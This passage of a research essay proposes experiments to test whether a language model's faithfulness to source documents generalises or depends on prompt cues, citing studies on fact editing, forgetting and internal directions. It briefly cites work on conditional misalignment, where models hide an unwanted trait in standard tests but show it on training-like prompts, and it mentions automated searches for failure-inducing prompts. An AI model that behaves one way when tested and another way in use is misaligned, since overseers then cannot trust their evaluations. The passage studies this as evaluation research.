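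The models learned the facts but relied on the grammar to know which fact to give. Accuracy was close to zero on test prompts that had no grammar and only listed examples, such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the right continuation is "Greece".

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on similar lists with only one to five tokens of grammar. That was too little to identify the attribute reliably, so the examples in the list indicated it better. Fine-tuning used half of the subjects, but the models then did well on the other half, and also in the format with no grammar. They already had the facts from pretraining, so they learned a new way to work out which fact the prompt required.

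This suggests that making a cue unreliable can make a model rely more on the rest of the prompt. But these models only had to infer which of eight attributes the items in a list shared, which is much simpler than working out whether a user wants a document's answer or the truth.

Other work gives reasons to expect habits to survive. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models that showed no sign of an unwanted trait in standard tests could still show it when the prompt resembled their training data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), behaviour depended more on a special token than on what the prompt meant. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with ordinary synonyms often produced the same behaviour, though the effect's strength varied widely between training runs.

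The main confound in the randomised experiment is that prompts with the label in unpredictable places are more varied, and variety might help by itself. Adding a second, irrelevant label at random to the linked version would bring the two versions closer in variety.

### Changing one fact in the source

A grounded claim should change when the relevant part of the source changes, and stay the same otherwise. To test this, researchers can edit one fact in a document and compare the model's replies to the two versions. For example, they might change George Harrison's birth year in the earlier paragraph from 1943 to 1941. If the model's summary gives his age when his first solo album came out, that age should change from 25 to 27, and the release date should stay the same.

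The number 27 doesn't appear anywhere in the edited paragraph, so the model can't copy it. It also contradicts Harrison's real age, so the model is unlikely to have remembered it. A good measure is

tracking = % of dependent claims that change correctly − % that change the same way after an irrelevant edit

The irrelevant edit might change the colour of the album cover. It shows how often the model's answer varies for other reasons, such as randomness in its output.

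This experiment distinguishes grounding from copying and memory, but separating a disposition from a habit requires running it both with and without the usual cue. If the model has a disposition, its claims should follow the edits about equally well in both conditions, whereas with a habit they should stop doing so when the cue is removed.

Researchers can also keep a string in the document and change whether it is relevant. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) does this with a recipe that must be vegan. Both versions of the text contain the words "eggs and mascarpone", but one recommends them and the other says to avoid them. A model that copies the nearest ingredients would treat both versions the same way.

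*MisleadQA* allows a similar comparison because its false and inapplicable passages for each question contain the same wrong answer. If the models only copied, they would choose that answer about equally often with either passage. Five of the six models chose it 64–85% of the time with the false passage but only 16–26% with the inapplicable one. The sixth, OLMo-2-13B, chose it 77% of the time with the false passage and 73% with the inapplicable one, which is close to the equal rates expected from copying.

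Editing a fact can also confound the experiment by making the document inconsistent or implausible. If a biography says Harrison was born in 1941 but still describes him as 17 in 1960, the model has good reason to doubt the new date. Experimenters can avoid conflicts with the model's memory by using invented people and private records, and conflicts within the document by checking every sentence that depends on the edited fact.

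### Training on something else

Models often go through more training after they have learned to be faithful. Researchers could continue training models A and B on material with no documents, such as arithmetic, then measure their faithfulness again with and without the cue.

If the model has a disposition to be faithful, its faithfulness scores with and without the cue should stay level or fall together after the arithmetic training. If it has only a habit, it might stay faithful when cued but lose any gains it had made without the cue. The control is a model that had the arithmetic training but not the faithfulness training, because arithmetic training alone could change how a model uses documents.

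How long a behaviour lasts is weak evidence about how general it is, because a narrow habit can be very durable and a general tendency can be easy to disrupt. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) showed that a fall in scores doesn't prove that the model has lost what it learned.

Researchers taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But when they briefly retrained it on half of the original questions, it answered nearly 100% of the other half correctly. Even at the end of training on the new people, the same retraining brought its accuracy on that other half back to 96%.

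The model had therefore retained the facts. Zheng and colleagues describe performance as a combination of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the model's ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. On this view, fine-tuning often changes which task the model performs in response to a prompt, and changes its underlying knowledge much less. Faithfulness could work the same way. After arithmetic training, a model might still be able to ground its answers in a source but be less likely to treat a question as one that calls for grounding.

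A short refresher could help separate the possibilities. After the arithmetic, the researchers would retrain the model on a few cued examples, then test it with and without the cue. If faithfulness returned in both conditions, the general tendency probably survived. If it returned only with the cue, the model probably kept a habit. The control model should get the same refresher, to show how much a few examples can teach from scratch.

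Some of these experiments need no new training, because Zahraei and colleagues already measured faithfulness at each released stage of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3. Adding requests in unfamiliar wording to their tests would show whether the later training stages affected cued and uncued faithfulness equally.

### Reading and setting the switch in other formats

An internal direction helps determine whether a model answers from a passage or from memory. Earlier tests of this direction kept parts of the usual prompt, so it's unclear whether it has the same effect with other prompts.

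To find out, researchers could locate the direction using standard prompts and then measure how much of it is present in prompts about the niece's map and the pupil's test. With *T* for the task and *M* for the marker as before, each coded as 1 or 0, they would then fit

reading = *a* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *M*

If the model has a grounding disposition, *b* should be large and *c* close to zero, because the reading depends on the task. If it has a habit, the reverse should be true. Separating *b* from *c* requires prompts where the marker and the task disagree.

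Showing that a model represents something doesn't show that the model uses it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested three versions of Qwen on 500 invented scenarios and found that the features of evidence the models could identify often differed from those that influenced their decisions. Similarly, models in *MisleadQA* chose a passage's answer 20.3% of the time even when they correctly judged, in a separate request, that the passage didn't apply to the question.

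So the researchers would also need to set the value along the direction themselves. In a map prompt where the model wrongly answers Paris, they could replace the value with the one from a standard prompt and see whether the answer becomes London. They could use random directions of the same size as a control. Vasudeva and colleagues did something similar in their tiny models, replacing the internal pattern for one kind of attribute with the pattern for another. The output moved towards the new attribute, but this took a much larger replacement when the original grammar patterns had been less distinct.

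Internal directions can depend on the prompt format, which confounds tests of whether they transfer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) looked for directions that distinguish true statements from false ones, with and without an instruction to judge correctness. For simple factual tasks, the directions from the two kinds of prompt were almost at right angles, and a direction learned without the instruction didn't work reliably on prompts that included it. A failure to transfer might therefore mean that the model has no general switch between sources, or that the switch lies along a different direction in the new format. Fitting a new direction in the second format would help distinguish these explanations. If that direction controls the answer, the model can still choose between sources in that format, and behavioural tests are needed to show what determines the choice.

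### Cues that nobody tested

Even if a model does well in all six experiments, the prompts may share some feature that nobody varied. They might all be in English, for example, or contain a single document of less than a page. A model whose faithfulness depended on that feature would pass every test and fail on prompts without it. Testing more varied prompts can rule out such features one at a time, but not all of them.

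This objection is correct, but it applies to every disposition. Nobody has struck a glass in every possible way, and people still have good evidence that glasses are fragile. The experiments can establish how far the faithfulness extends.

Random sampling can put a fairly precise limit on how often a model fails to give grounded answers within a defined collection of prompts. Suppose researchers draw 60 wordings at random from a large collection of real requests, and the model gives grounded answers to all 60. If it failed on 5% of the collection, its chance of passing all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The researchers can therefore be about 95% confident that it fails on less than 5% of the collection. The result doesn't extend to prompts unlike those in the collection, such as the output of a software tool.

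Random samples often miss rare failures, so it makes sense to search for them as well. Murray and colleagues built a tool that generates prompts from combinations of features, keeps the features that most often lead to a chosen failure, and repeats. It found misplaced behaviour in all seven models they tested. Most of those failures persisted after small changes in wording, so they didn't depend on one exact prompt. A search like this shows that a failure exists but not how common it is, because it deliberately looks for the worst cases.

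The most useful result would therefore be a separate transfer ratio for each kind of prompt, together with the worst failures found. A model might have a ratio of 0.9 for everyday questions about a document, 0.6 for long reports and 0.2 for tool outputs. Saying simply that this model has or lacks a grounding disposition would be misleading, because its faithfulness is fairly general for some uses and depends mostly on a cue for others.
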